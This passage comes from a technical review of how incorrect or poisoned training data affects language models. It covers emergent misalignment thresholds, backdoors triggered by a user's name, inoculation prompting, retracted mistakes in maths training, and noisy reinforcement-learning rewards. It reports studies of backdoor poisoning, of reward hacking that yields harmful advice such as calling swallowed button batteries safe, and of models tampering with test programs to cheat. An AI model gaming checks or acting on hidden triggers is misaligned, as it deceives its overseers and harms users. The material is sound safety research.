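Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They traced the features to web documents about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents didn't reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same content did. Dark fiction in a training set is therefore unlikely to do as much harm as an equal share of bad answers in the assistant's own voice.

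### How many bad answers it takes

Wang and colleagues varied the fraction of incorrect answers in fine-tuning sets of 6,000 examples. They tested each model on 44 questions that might draw out bad behaviour, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. With subtly incorrect health advice, misaligned answers appeared when 25% of the examples were incorrect, while with insecure code they appeared at 75%, and then only mildly.

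Training had changed the models below this apparent threshold, before the test could detect it. At a dose of 5%, the toxic-persona feature was already substantially more active, though the models still scored 0% on the questions.

One reason is that a short test misses rare events. Suppose a model gives a misaligned answer once in 500 attempts, and a researcher collects ten answers to each of the 44 questions. The chance of seeing no misaligned answer is 0.998⁴⁴⁰, or about 41%. At the same rate, a million answers would include about 2,000 misaligned ones.

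The questions can also be too unlike the training data. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, varying the share of insecure code from 0% to 100%, generally with three seeds per share. They asked the usual questions both plainly and with an instruction to write the answer as a string of text in a Python program. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers.

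| Share of insecure code | GPT-4o: plain, Python format | GPT-4.1: plain, Python format |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | below 0.4, 22.3 | below 2.1, 31.2 |
| 90% | below 0.4, 25.0 | below 2.1, 43.3 |

With plain questions, GPT-4o seems to have a threshold above 90% bad data. With the Python format, the pattern is closer to saturation, since most of the harm appears by 20% and some misalignment appeared even at 5%. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment, meaning bad behaviour that appears only when the prompt shares features with the bad training data. Those features can be harmless in themselves. After training on recipes in which only the fish dishes were poisonous, a model gave normal answers to someone bored on a road trip but misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to someone bored on a fishing trip.

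*How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (Ouyang, T and Jin, 2025) also reports high thresholds on standard questions. Its graphs show noticeable misalignment only when more than 75% of the answers are wrong, and none when the wrong answers are code. But it also states that making 10% to 25% of the answers wrong raised dangerous outputs tenfold, so it adds little support for any particular threshold.

A misalignment rate of a few per cent is weak evidence of harm from bad answers unless the researchers also train a comparison model on good ones. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, rescored identical answers with different automated judges and scoring rules, and the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned a small model on harmless but odd material, such as unpopular artistic tastes, and 5.9% of its coherent answers then counted as misaligned.

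### Timing, model and training length

Emergent misalignment is easy to reverse, at least on the standard questions. Wang and colleagues took the model trained on 6,000 insecure answers and fine-tuned it further on secure code. After about 120 examples, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned.

Across both stages, 98% of the examples were still insecure. If the 120 correct examples had been mixed in with the insecure ones, they would probably have made little difference. As with Tice and colleagues' accounts of misaligned AI, we can't infer much from the overall share unless we also know what the model was trained on last.

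The repair is less complete under a closer test. Dubiński and colleagues trained a similar model on 10,000 good conversations after the insecure code. Misalignment was then close to zero on plain questions but about ten times as common with the Python format, at 0.41%, which is still far lower than before the repair.

The same fraction of bad examples can also affect different models very differently. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code alone, using two seeds each, and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. Only two, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became significantly more misaligned with both seeds. Three more did so with one seed. The effect was generally stronger in larger models.

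They also saved each model several times during training and looked for the last point at which it wasn't significantly more misaligned than its secure copy. The table shows how much of the insecure-coding skill each affected model had learned by then.

| Model and seed | Last safe step, out of 40 | Skill learned by then |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, first | 8 | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, second | 8 | 100% |
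| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 36 | 99% |
| Qwen3-235B, first | 24 | 97% |
| Qwen3-235B, second | 12 | 75% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 32 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 28 | 87% |

In five of the seven cases, stopping early avoided the misalignment while keeping at least 90% of the skill. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that emergent misalignment comes from training for too long. They couldn't save intermediate versions of GPT-4o, but a much lower learning rate removed about three quarters of its misalignment and kept 98% of the skill.

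This is encouraging, but "safe" here means that a test found no significant difference, and such tests can miss a lot. When Schreiber and Goldstein used adversarial prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one. A developer who trained on insecure code by accident would also gain less from early stopping than the figures suggest, because the skill the model keeps is writing insecure code.

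The result is also specific to code. When they used reckless medical advice, all 12 models became misaligned, and early stopping never prevented this while keeping 90% of the skill. Vetter and colleagues' four models gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time after training on bad medical, legal or security advice, although all four were much smaller than the two models that code affected consistently. Schreiber and Goldstein think medical advice has a stronger effect because it is closer to the test questions, many of which concern harm and safety. That would also fit the lower threshold for health advice in the OpenAI experiment, although Wang and colleagues suspect the difference comes from how they generated the data.

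### A harm that peaks in the middle

So far, more bad data has meant more harm or no detectable change, though averages can hide exceptions. In Dubiński and colleagues' mixtures, the overall rate with the Python format rose steadily with the share of insecure code, but on some individual questions the rate peaked at a middle share and then fell. To check this, they trained six models at each of three shares, and the difference between peak and trough was too large to be due to chance.

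Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found a much stronger version. They studied backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a particular cue. Their main experiment used a harmless behaviour, answering in German when the user's name was Michael.

The training examples were lists of numbers that contained no German. A copy of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote the poisoned lists for a user named Michael after being instructed to use only German. The same model wrote the clean lists for other users without that instruction. Earlier research on subliminal learning had shown that a model can pick up a trait from unrelated data like this if a copy of the same model with that trait generated the data.

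Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 30,000 lists and then asked it everyday questions in Michael's name. The model answered in German 58.7% of the time when 30% of the lists were poisoned, and 0% of the time when all were clean or all were poisoned. Without the name, it didn't answer in German at any poisoning rate.

The rise and fall in the rate is more certain than the exact peak. In a second set of runs, the rate at 30% was only 36.7%, and it was highest at 35%. The same pattern also appeared with Spanish and French.

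A model trained on 5,000 poisoned lists alone never answered in German. After training on the same lists plus 100,000 clean ones, it answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael. Longer training didn't cause the difference, since training for the same number of steps on the poisoned lists alone still gave 0%.

The effect doesn't depend on subliminal learning. Clarke and colleagues trained a small network to classify handwritten digits, some of which carried a white patch and the wrong label "7". They then tested it on patched digits of kinds that had never carried the patch in training, and it classified 9.8% of them as sevens. When they added unpatched, correctly labelled digits of the mislabelled kinds to the training data, the rate rose to 60.5%. Adding the same number of other correctly labelled digits instead lowered it to 6.2%.

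The experiment closest to a safety problem used reward hacking, or scoring well by gaming the measure of success. For example, when a user asked for a definition and said the score would depend on the share of technical keywords, the assistant replied with little more than a list of keywords. Each reward-hacking example had a system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation) that gave the model only one goal, to pass the grading script. The clean examples were honest answers to similar tasks with an ordinary system prompt. Every training set had 970 examples.

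| Training data | Misaligned answers under the grading-script prompt |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 4.3% |
| All clean | 5.4% |
| 20% reward hacking | 15.7% |
| All reward hacking | 6.7% |

The model trained on the 20% mixture did much more than game scores. It told someone whose young niece might have swallowed a button battery that such batteries are safe to swallow. Under the ordinary prompt, its rate was 4.5%, about the same as the original model's. The rates for trained models come from the worst of five checkpoints in each run, which inflates them slightly, but not enough to explain a gap of nine points.

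### Why clean data can strengthen a cue

Clarke and colleagues explain the peak with a regression on two features, the task and the cue. Poisoned examples contain the task, the cue and the trait, so either feature could explain the trait. Clean examples contain the task without the trait, which leaves the cue as the only good explanation.

Let t be the part of the trait that the model attributes to the task, and g the part that it attributes to the cue. With n_p poisoned and n_c clean examples, training minimises

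n_p(1 − t − g)² + n_c·t² + a·t² + c·g².

The first term is the error on the poisoned examples, where the two parts should add up to 1. The second is the error on the clean examples, where the task appears alone and the trait should be 0. The last two terms are a ridge penalty, like the one that input noise produces in linear regression. A whole request with its answer format is a much stronger feature than a single name, so a smaller coefficient has the same effect and incurs a smaller penalty. Therefore, *a* is much smaller than *c*.

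Setting the slopes for t and g to zero gives

(a + n_c)·t = c·g.

Clarke and colleagues illustrate this with a = 50 and c = 1,500. Without clean examples, t is then 30 times g, so the trait depends almost entirely on the task. An everyday question in Michael's name contains the cue but not the task, so it hardly elicits the trait. With 21,000 clean examples, g is 14 times t, and the same question does elicit the trait. The table gives the split for 30,000 examples.

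| Poisoned share | Attributed to the task | Attributed to the cue |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 4% | 64% |
| 30% | 6% | 81% |
| 50% | 8% | 83% |
| 90% | 32% | 65% |
| 100% | 97% | 3% |

At low doses, the model has too few poisoned examples to overcome the penalty on the cue, and at very high doses it has too few clean ones to rule out the task. The peak is at 50% if the clean tasks are just like the poisoned ones, and it moves to lower doses as the two kinds of task become less alike.

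Measurements inside Qwen3-8B fit this account. Clarke and colleagues found the direction in which the model's activations move when it is told to use German. Training on poisoned lists alone moved the activations in that direction for every name, by 100 units for Michael and 51 for others. Training on the mixture moved them 600 units in that direction for Michael and hardly at all for anyone else.

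The regression implies that poisoned data alone should never produce the behaviour, but a second model, Gemma 3 4B, learned it from a large enough poisoned set. The regression also puts the drop at high doses too close to 100%. In a longer run with a million examples, German answers were already rare when 95% of the lists were poisoned.

### What partial cleaning can do

Correcting only part of a bad dataset produces the kind of mixture that did the most harm in these experiments, because a corrected answer to the same sort of task is the closest possible contrast to a bad one. Unrelated clean data had less effect. When Clarke and colleagues replaced the honest answers in the reward-hacking experiment with school mathematics problems, misalignment was 6.0%, no higher than with reward hacking alone. When they used general instructions instead, it was 9.7%.

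Partial cleaning can create a backdoor this way only if something distinguishes the remaining bad examples. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from all the number lists, the German answers disappeared in all nine settings they tried. So correcting a random half of a dataset shouldn't create a backdoor, but a filter that works on most sources could if it misses one that has its own template or typical system prompt.

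Testing a batch on its own is also unreliable. A model trained only on the reward-hacking examples looked almost normal, even under the prompt that later brought out the bad behaviour. The developer needs to test a model trained on the final mixture, using prompts that imitate each source. Clarke and colleagues also suggest removing or standardising the features that identify a source before mixing the data.

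A fully poisoned dataset is still not a good choice. On the German curve, 0% and 100% are equally good, but only because the test measures a single behaviour. Risky financial advice did harm by itself, and Clarke and colleagues found no case in which the harm appeared only when clean data was mixed in. A model trained on 1,500 such answers without a cue gave misaligned answers 19% to 25% of the time. Adding 30,000 ordinary examples cut this to between 3% and 6%. Thorough cleaning is safe on both curves, but partial cleaning helps on one and hurts on the other.

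The language-model experiments used two small models and data the researchers constructed for the purpose. No one yet knows whether the effect occurs by accident in a large developer's training data.

### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

Some developers deliberately attach a cue to bad examples. In inoculation prompting, the training prompt asks for the bad behaviour, and the developer leaves that request out when people use the model. If the request already explains the behaviour, training is less likely to change the model's general character. The examples in which users asked for insecure code for a security course had much the same effect.

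*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that the prompt has to describe the behaviour. A prompt that mentioned insecure code reduced emergent misalignment, while an irrelevant one and a similarly worded placebo did not. With the risky financial advice, Clarke and colleagues found that inoculation reduced the share of misaligned answers from 54.0% to 11.3%, although the prompt made no clear difference at a higher learning rate.

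It can also work in reinforcement learning. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small models solved arithmetic puzzles and could cheat by tampering with the test program. When the prompt included a hint about this loophole, they cheated nearly 100% of the time in training. When the researchers removed the hint, the models almost stopped cheating.

Removing the inoculation prompt makes the test easy, though. With the prompt present, the financial-advice model was misaligned 53.4% of the time, about as often as the model trained without inoculation. Inoculation had tied the bad behaviour to a cue but had not removed it, as the regression would suggest.

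Users may supply that cue without meaning to. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The model later gave misaligned answers under very different prompts, including an instruction to be truth-seeking. In another experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers that fitted Hitler's biography, with an inoculation prompt to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Seven of ten such models then called themselves Hitler in at most 1% of answers, compared with 31% for models without inoculation. The rate was close to 100% with the inoculation prompt back in place, and it was substantial even with an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters. A differently worded inoculation prompt worked much better, and only very similar prompts brought the persona back.

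*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts revive the behaviour most strongly when they produce internal activations in the model close to those produced by the training context. Similarity in activations predicted a prompt's effect better than similarity in wording did.

One remedy is a cue that users can't type. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) used a specially trained token in place of an English label for the unwanted trait. After standard inoculation, typing the label brought misalignment back in 12% to 32% of answers. After inoculation with the special token, typing the label brought it back in at most 8%, though one of the three models lost part of a behaviour the training was meant to teach.

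A model trained with a special token can still respond to other cues. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used a token for a "quarantine" setting. Later telling the model in plain English that it was in quarantine mode raised its misalignment from 0.21 to 0.51. The researchers had found this and other cues by asking such models for synonyms of the token, which may be a more demanding test than typing the original label.

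A developer who can identify the bad examples in existing data well enough to put a special prompt on them, as inoculation requires, could usually delete them instead. Inoculation has a clearer use in reinforcement learning, where the model produces the bad behaviour itself during training. Dubiński and colleagues note that Anthropic has used it there. They approximated that case by training GPT-4.1 on wrong answers that it had written itself under the inoculation prompt. When given that prompt again, the model gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers. It gave none under related prompts. Training on the model's own answers helped DeepSeek-V3.1 considerably but didn't help Qwen3-32B.

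## Wrong steps and wrong rewards in reasoning training

Training on worked solutions that contain mistakes can make a language model better at mathematics, if each mistake is retracted right after it appears. Wrong rewards in reinforcement learning have not produced a similar gain. They slow learning, and past a certain point they make the model worse. Researchers disagree about how much harm moderate reward noise does, partly because some studied errors that vary between attempts at the same question, while others studied errors that stay the same for a given question throughout training.

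### Mistakes followed by corrections

In inoculation prompting, the developer labels a bad example before it begins, but a worked solution can also label a mistake afterwards by retracting it. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested this in pretraining with artificial school mathematics problems. Each problem described quantities, such as the number of backpacks in a school's film studios, some of which depended on others. A program wrote both the problems and the solutions, so the researchers knew which steps were wrong. They kept the arithmetic easy, so the hard part was finding a valid order of steps.

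The mistakes copied the most common error that models make on these problems, which is to start calculating a quantity before working out the quantities it depends on. At the start of each step, the program inserted such a false start with probability r, followed by a special token that meant "go back", and then drew again. The average number of false starts before each correct step is

r + r² + r³ + … = r/(1 − r).

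At r = 0.5, a solution therefore has about as many false starts as correct steps. Measured in steps, r is the dose.

The models were about the size of the smallest GPT-2, and all trained on the same number of tokens. Since false starts make solutions longer, the models given more of them trained on fewer problems. The table gives accuracy in per cent, first averaged over all the tests and then on one of the hardest, where problems needed 23 operations, compared with at most 15 in training.

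| Error rate r | All tests | 23-operation problems |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.8 | 78.3 |
| 0.05 | 93.3 | 78.8 |
| 0.1 | 94.9 | 81.7 |
| 0.2 | 96.2 | 88.3 |
| 0.4 | 96.4 | 90.2 |
| 0.5 | 97.5 | 94.5 |

Average accuracy rose with every increase in the error rate, so the experiment found no peak. Accuracy must peak somewhere above 0.5, because at a rate close to 1 a solution would consist almost entirely of false starts. Each score is the best of two seeds and two ways of generating the answer, which probably inflates all the scores a little. The increase from 96.2 to 96.4 is not meaningful by itself, but the overall rise is too steady to be chance.

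### What the correction adds

A model that trains only on correct solutions never practises continuing from an error. When it makes one in a test, nothing in its training data shows what should come next, and it usually carries on from the wrong step. Suppose that a solution has n steps, that the model goes wrong at each step with probability e, and that it repairs a fraction c of its errors. The chance of a fully correct solution is then roughly

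(1 − e(1 − c))ⁿ.

With 20 steps and a 2% error rate per step, a model that repairs none of its errors succeeds 67% of the time. If it repairs 80% of them, it succeeds 92% of the time. If training on mistakes also raised its error rate to 3%, it would still succeed 89% of the time. Training on an unmarked mistake can raise the error rate in the same way, but it doesn't teach the model to repair errors, because the rest of the solution builds on the mistake.

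The marked mistakes hardly raised e. Models trained at r = 0.2 made fewer than 0.3 retractions per problem, because a correct step was still the most likely continuation, with a probability of 80%. Models trained at r = 0.5 retracted more, two to four times per problem, but the errors in their training data were spread over many possible false starts. If two openings are correct and eight are wrong, each correct one has a probability of 25% and each wrong one about 6%, so a model that picks the most likely opening still picks a correct one. Leaving the false starts out of the training loss, so that the model received them as input but wasn't trained to produce them, made almost no difference (97.7% against 97.5% at r = 0.5).

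Models trained only on correct solutions already had internal information that could be used to detect errors. A lightly trained probe on their activations identified with 99% accuracy whether a quantity was ready to calculate. When Ye and colleagues used such a probe to make the model try again after an error, accuracy on one hard test rose only from 78% to 80%. Pretraining on corrected mistakes raised it to about 95%, so those examples must have taught the models something about finding another route.

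*Shape of Thought* (2025) fine-tuned a small model, Gemma-2B, on sets of solutions in which some were wrong throughout, with invented formulas and false lemmas, but were not marked as wrong. With up to 25% of the solutions flawed, accuracy matched that of a model trained on correct human-written solutions, but it was 5 points below that of a model trained on model-written solutions without the added errors. Beyond 25%, accuracy declined steadily. The apparent tolerance depends on the baseline, since a model may learn more easily from another model's style, which can hide the harm from the errors.

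### Corrections that are themselves wrong

Real mathematics texts don't come with a list of every possible false start, so Ye and colleagues tried two simpler ways of generating mistakes. One inserted the opening of a later step from the same solution too early. The other inserted any quantity from the problem that the solution hadn't used yet. Neither method checks whether the inserted step is really wrong at that point. The figures are average accuracies in per cent.

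| Error rate | Certain mistakes | Later step, moved forward | Any unused quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.8 |
| 0.05 | 93.3 | 94.1 | 91.0 |
| 0.1 | 94.9 | 95.5 | 92.6 |
| 0.2 | 96.2 | 95.1 | 93.5 |
| 0.5 | 97.5 | 74.6 | 88.9 |

Both low-effort methods produced an inverted U, with the best results at 0.1 and 0.2. This is probably because some of the inserted steps were valid, so the solutions retracted correct steps. The model still learns mostly from true corrections at a low rate, but at a high rate it also gets a lot of practice abandoning valid steps. In tests, these models did retract more often than models trained on inserted steps that were certain to be wrong. If this explanation is right, the harm at high rates comes from labeling valid steps as mistakes. A developer who uses a language model to write mistakes and corrections can expect a similar curve, because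 some of the model's corrections will also be wrong.

### Teaching correction later

The benefit was hard to add after pretraining. Ye and colleagues took a model pretrained on correct solutions and fine-tuned it on corrected mistakes at r = 0.2 with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them. Average accuracy was 91.8% before fine-tuning and between 85.2% and 92.9% after it, depending on the size of the additions and on whether the loss included the false starts. Pretraining on the same kind of data gave 96.2%. Retraining all the weights reached 96.9%, but used as many tokens as the original pretraining. Learning to correct mistakes therefore seems to require large changes to the network, which a long second stage of training can also make.

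That 2024 work used tiny models and artificial problems, but later studies have tried the idea on more realistic tasks. *RetrySQL* (2025) applied the same format, including the go-back token, to a code model that turns plain-language questions into database queries. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) is less encouraging. In that study, a teacher model with access to the right solution corrected a student model's errors, and the researchers kept only the corrections that passed a checker. With more corrections in training, the student got better at predicting held-out corrections. After 48 updates, however, all three versions trained on corrections recovered from errors less often than a version trained without them.

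The test was so small that each question was worth 4 to 5 points of accuracy. The starting accuracy was already 86% to 92%, and the corrections replaced ordinary training. Still, the outcome fits the LoRA result, since a modest amount of late training taught the model the form of a correction but not how to find the right answer.

### How rewards train a model

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model usually makes a group of attempts at each question, often 8 or 16. Once a checker has scored them 1 or 0, a common algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), calculates an advantage for each attempt:

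advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards in the group.

If two attempts out of eight are right, each right one has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Training makes attempts with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If all eight get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

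A checker can fail in two ways. A false positive is a reward for a wrong answer, for instance when the tests for a program miss a bug. A false negative is a missing reward for a right answer, for instance when the checker doesn't recognise that two formulas are equal. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how the two combine. If FP is the share of wrong answers that get a reward, and FN is the share of right answers that don't, the direction of learning depends on

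J = 1 − FP − FN.

J is the chance that a right answer gets a reward minus the chance that a wrong one does. If FP = 20% and FN = 10%, then J = 0.7. If the model gets 30 of 100 attempts right, the checker rewards 27 of those and 14 of the 70 wrong ones. About a third of the rewards go to wrong answers, but a right attempt is still 4.5 times as likely to get a reward as a wrong one.

### A threshold at J = 0

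Let w be the share of attempts that are wrong, and σ the standard deviation of the rewards the checker gives. In the simplest version of the theory, with only one kind of right answer and one kind of wrong answer, w falls at a speed proportional to

(J/σ) × w²(1 − w)².

When J is positive, w falls towards zero. When J is zero, the rewards carry no information and w stays the same on average. When J is negative, training makes wrong answers more common. If the two error rates are equal, J is zero when both are 50%. Noise does not help at any value of J. At any given w, for example, the model learns more slowly from a checker with J = 0.7 than from a perfect one.

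Rad and colleagues sum this up by saying that noise changes how fast a model learns but not where it ends up. That is true of their formula if training goes on forever, but the slowdown gets worse as the model improves. If the checker accepts 20% of wrong attempts and rejects 10% of right ones, learning runs at about 65% of the clean speed when 70% of attempts are wrong, and at less than a quarter of it when only 1% are wrong. By then nearly every attempt is right, so most of the attempts that go unrewarded are correct ones that the checker rejected. A developer with a fixed budget would therefore end up with a less accurate model.

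The experiment trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 10,239 Python problems and flipped the checker's verdicts at random. The model solved 12.8% of the validation problems before training. The table shows the average of five runs for each setting.

| False positives | False negatives | J | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
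| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The change of direction at zero is clear, but the collapse at −0.1 is sharper than such a slightly misleading checker would suggest. The researchers note that this may be because answers over the length limit got no reward, which adds false negatives and lowers the true J. The runs were also too short, at two passes over the data, to show whether the noisy ones would have caught up with the clean ones.

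At J = 0.3, false negatives did less harm than false positives. The formula predicts this for hard problems. If one attempt in eight is right, a 70% false-positive rate also rewards about five of the seven wrong ones. With a 70% false-negative rate, the right attempt often gets no reward, but no wrong attempt is rewarded. At the model's starting accuracy, J/σ is about 2.3 times as large with false negatives as with false positives. False negatives could become the more harmful error late in a longer run, when most attempts are right.

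### The dataset that wasn't fully wrong

The theory suggests that models can't learn from entirely wrong rewards. Shao and colleagues reported an apparent counterexample in 2025, but Zhu and Kang found that at least 16% of the answers in the supposedly all-wrong mathematics dataset they used were right.

The researchers first checked 20 of the supposedly wrong answers and found that 8 were right. Some problems had several valid answers, but the original dataset listed only one. In other cases, the matching program had failed to recognise a right answer because it was in a different format. The researchers then had GPT-5 Pro list all valid answers to each problem, used a program and a second model to compare these with the "wrong" answers, and refined the process by hand until a sample of 100 showed no errors. Finally, they removed the answers that were right.

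Training on wrong answers to the remaining problems lowered the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, by 9.0 points on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, compared with training on correct answers. Rewarding any boxed answer gave about the same score. With 10% wrong answers, the loss was 1.5 points, which is hard to tell from chance by itself because the standard error is about 1.9 points for a model that answers three quarters of 500 questions correctly. The steady decline at higher percentages is better evidence that small amounts of wrong answers do some harm.

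Zhu and Kang tried five newer training algorithms with 50% noise, and all of them still scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below training on clean data. One of the five was designed for noisy rewards, and they gave it the true error rate.

They also tested errors that people had made. In a random sample of 600 training examples from BIRD, a collection of questions with matching database queries, 372 needed correction. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters all scored higher after training on the corrected version than on the original, by 5.7 to 12.1 points. This is probably the most useful result for a developer, since it measures the gain from cleaning a dataset that people actually use.

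### Errors per attempt and errors per question

Two studies from April 2026 reached milder conclusions. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on simple Python problems. Each time a problem came up, they had a fixed probability of reversing the test results for the whole group of attempts. The table gives the average percentage of tests passed late in training.

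| Chance of reversal | Runs | Tests passed | Difference from clean, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 89.0 | |
| 5% | 3 | 88.2 | −0.8 (−4.3 to +2.7) |
| 10% | 6 | 88.4 | −0.6 (−3.0 to +1.8) |
| 20% | 4 | 88.4 | −0.6 (−2.9 to +1.8) |
| 30% | 4 | 87.0 | −2.0 (−4.2 to +0.2) |
| 40% | 4 | 80.6 | −8.4 (−13.1 to −3.8) |

This looks like a threshold between 30% and 40%, but the intervals are wide. At 10%, the data are compatible with anything from a 3-point loss to a gain of almost 2 points. Zhu and Kang's 1.5-point loss at that dose lies well inside this interval, so the two studies don't really contradict each other there. The intervals also understate the uncertainty, because every run was tested on the same 90 validation problems.

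The noise was of an unusually forgiving kind. Reversing every result in a group turns each advantage A into −A. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is

(1 − p)A + p(−A) = (1 − 2p)A,

so at 20% the model still gets 60% of the clean signal, pointing the right way. A group in which every attempt is right also stays harmless, because all its rewards remain equal. If the checker instead misjudges a single attempt in a group of 16 right ones, that attempt gets an advantage of −3.9, and training pushes hard against a correct answer. In a test at 10% noise, reversing whole groups lowered the best score from 90.0% to 89.1%, while reversing single attempts lowered it to 86.4%. That last figure rests on two runs.

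Plesner and colleagues redrew errors at every encounter, so those errors can average out over training, but a wrong reference answer introduces the same error on every attempt. The checker rejects every right attempt at such a question, so FN is 100% and J = −FP. Suppose the stored answer is the model's most common mistake and accounts for half of its wrong attempts. Then J is −0.5 on that question, however good the checker is on others. If 30% of questions are like this and the rest are clean, J averages 0.55 over the dataset, higher than the 0.4 that results from reversing 30% of rewards at random. But more training only reinforces the wrong answers, and accuracy depends on how well learning from the clean questions generalizes.

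Zhu and Kang's training records fit this account. The wrong answers came from the same model they trained, so it already tended to produce them. The model earned 149% more reward on the wrong answers than on the correct ones, and its attempts became less varied.

Using random numbers as reference answers did even more damage, leaving the model 6.7 to 27.8 points below where it started. By the formula, J should be close to zero in this case, so performance should have changed little. One possible explanation is that almost every attempt fails, so when one of 16 matches the random number by chance, it gets an advantage of +3.9.

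Fixed wrong answers don't always do visible harm, though. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) replaced up to 90% of the correct answers with the model's most frequent wrong answer. In most settings, results stayed close to those from clean training when up to 30% were replaced. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science up to 70%, but Llama models in those subjects, and a Qwen model on graph puzzles, got worse at 50% and above.

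The difference seems to come from what the models had learned before. Qwen models improved almost as much from 8 mathematics problems as from 2,048, so the 614 clean problems left after 70% were corrupted were probably plenty. A Llama model earned nearly the same training reward at every level of corruption, which suggests that it memorised wrong answers as easily as right ones. After Rahman and colleagues trained a Llama base model on 52 billion tokens of mathematics and then on written-out reasoning, it made progress in later training even with 70% of the answers wrong. The level of corruption one model tolerates is therefore a poor guide to what another will tolerate.

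Some of the remaining disagreement may come from the noise itself, because an unrecognised right answer would probably appear as the model's most frequent "wrong" answer. The actual share of noise in this experiment could therefore be lower than the stated one, as it was in the dataset that Zhu and Kang rechecked. The rest may come from how the results are described, since a loss of 2 or 3 points can look "close to clean" on a graph and still matter to a developer.

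Language models used as checkers are likely to make another kind of persistent error, repeatedly misjudging the same kinds of answer. Plesner and colleagues replaced the program tests with such judges in one run each. With a judge of 30 billion parameters, the best score was 87.1%, compared with 90.0% for real tests. With a judge of 4 billion parameters, the best score was 70.4%, and performance then declined while the scores the judge gave kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct code, but the smaller one also accepted more wrong code. The model may have learned to write code that the smaller judge wrongly accepted, although a single run can't establish that.

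### Does reward noise ever help?

None of these studies shows a real gain from noisy rewards over clean ones, although a few individual scores were higher with noise. In the experiments of Plesner and colleagues, Qwen3 8B wrote fully correct programs on 84.1% of attempts with 10% noise and on 81.4% with none. But each figure averages the best points of only two runs, and the larger set of runs in the table shows a slight loss with 10% noise. On graduate-level science questions, the model scored 60.4% and 60.3% with noise and 60.0% without, but each score comes from one run, and the differences amount to less than one question in 198. A Llama model's best score was 67.8% with 5% noise and 65.8% with clean rewards, but the noisy score also comes from a single run. The researchers say that such results don't establish a benefit.

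Noise could conceivably help by jolting a model out of a mediocre solution that it would otherwise keep refining. Plesner and colleagues illustrate this with a toy problem, finding the lowest point of a bumpy surface, in which some noisy searches escaped a dip that trapped the clean ones. The toy problem used a different kind of noise, and they haven't tested the idea in language models. There is better evidence that removing errors helps. Plesner and colleagues report that a system called TinyV rechecks mathematics answers that a rule-based checker has rejected, and that restoring the missing rewards improved training.

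## How to locate an optimum reliably

The few noisy-reward scores that beat clean training came from one or two runs each. Many of the peaks in earlier sections have almost as little evidence behind them, and chance can easily produce such peaks. To find a real optimum, a researcher needs enough repeated runs, a test that doesn't assume the shape of the curve, and a comparison that changes only the noise.

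### How chance makes a peak

Suppose a certain kind of noise has no effect, and a researcher tests six doses of it, starting at 0%. Random differences between training runs decide which dose scores best, and each dose is equally likely to do so. Four of the six doses lie between zero and the largest, so the experiment appears to show an interior optimum two-thirds of the time.

The winning score is also too high on average. If s is the standard deviation between seeds and each dose gets n seeds, the average score at a dose has a standard error of s/√n. If five non-zero doses have the same true score, the best measured score exceeds it by about 1.16 standard errors on average. With a standard deviation of 0.7 points and one run per dose, noise alone produces an apparent gain of 0.8 points. With ten doses, the excess rises to about 1.54 standard errors.

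A significance test on the best-scoring noise fraction doesn't correct for having picked it from several. In a two-sided 5% test, a fraction with no real effect has a 2.5% chance of looking significantly better than zero noise. When a researcher compares five such fractions with the same zero-noise baseline, the chance that at least one looks significantly better is about 9%.

A smooth rise and fall is better evidence of an optimum than a single high point, especially when there are many doses. If the true curve is flat and the scores differ only by noise, every order of the scores is equally likely. Six scores can come in 720 orders, and 30 of those rise steadily to an interior peak and then fall steadily, so a flat curve produces a clean hump about 4% of the time. With four doses, it does so 25% of the time. Researchers also tend to measure several outcomes, which raises the chance of a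 false hump. With six doses and ten independent outcomes, the chance of at least one is about 35%.

### How many runs a small gain needs

To detect a true gain of d points between two doses, with 80% power in a two-sided 5% test, the number of seeds per dose is roughly

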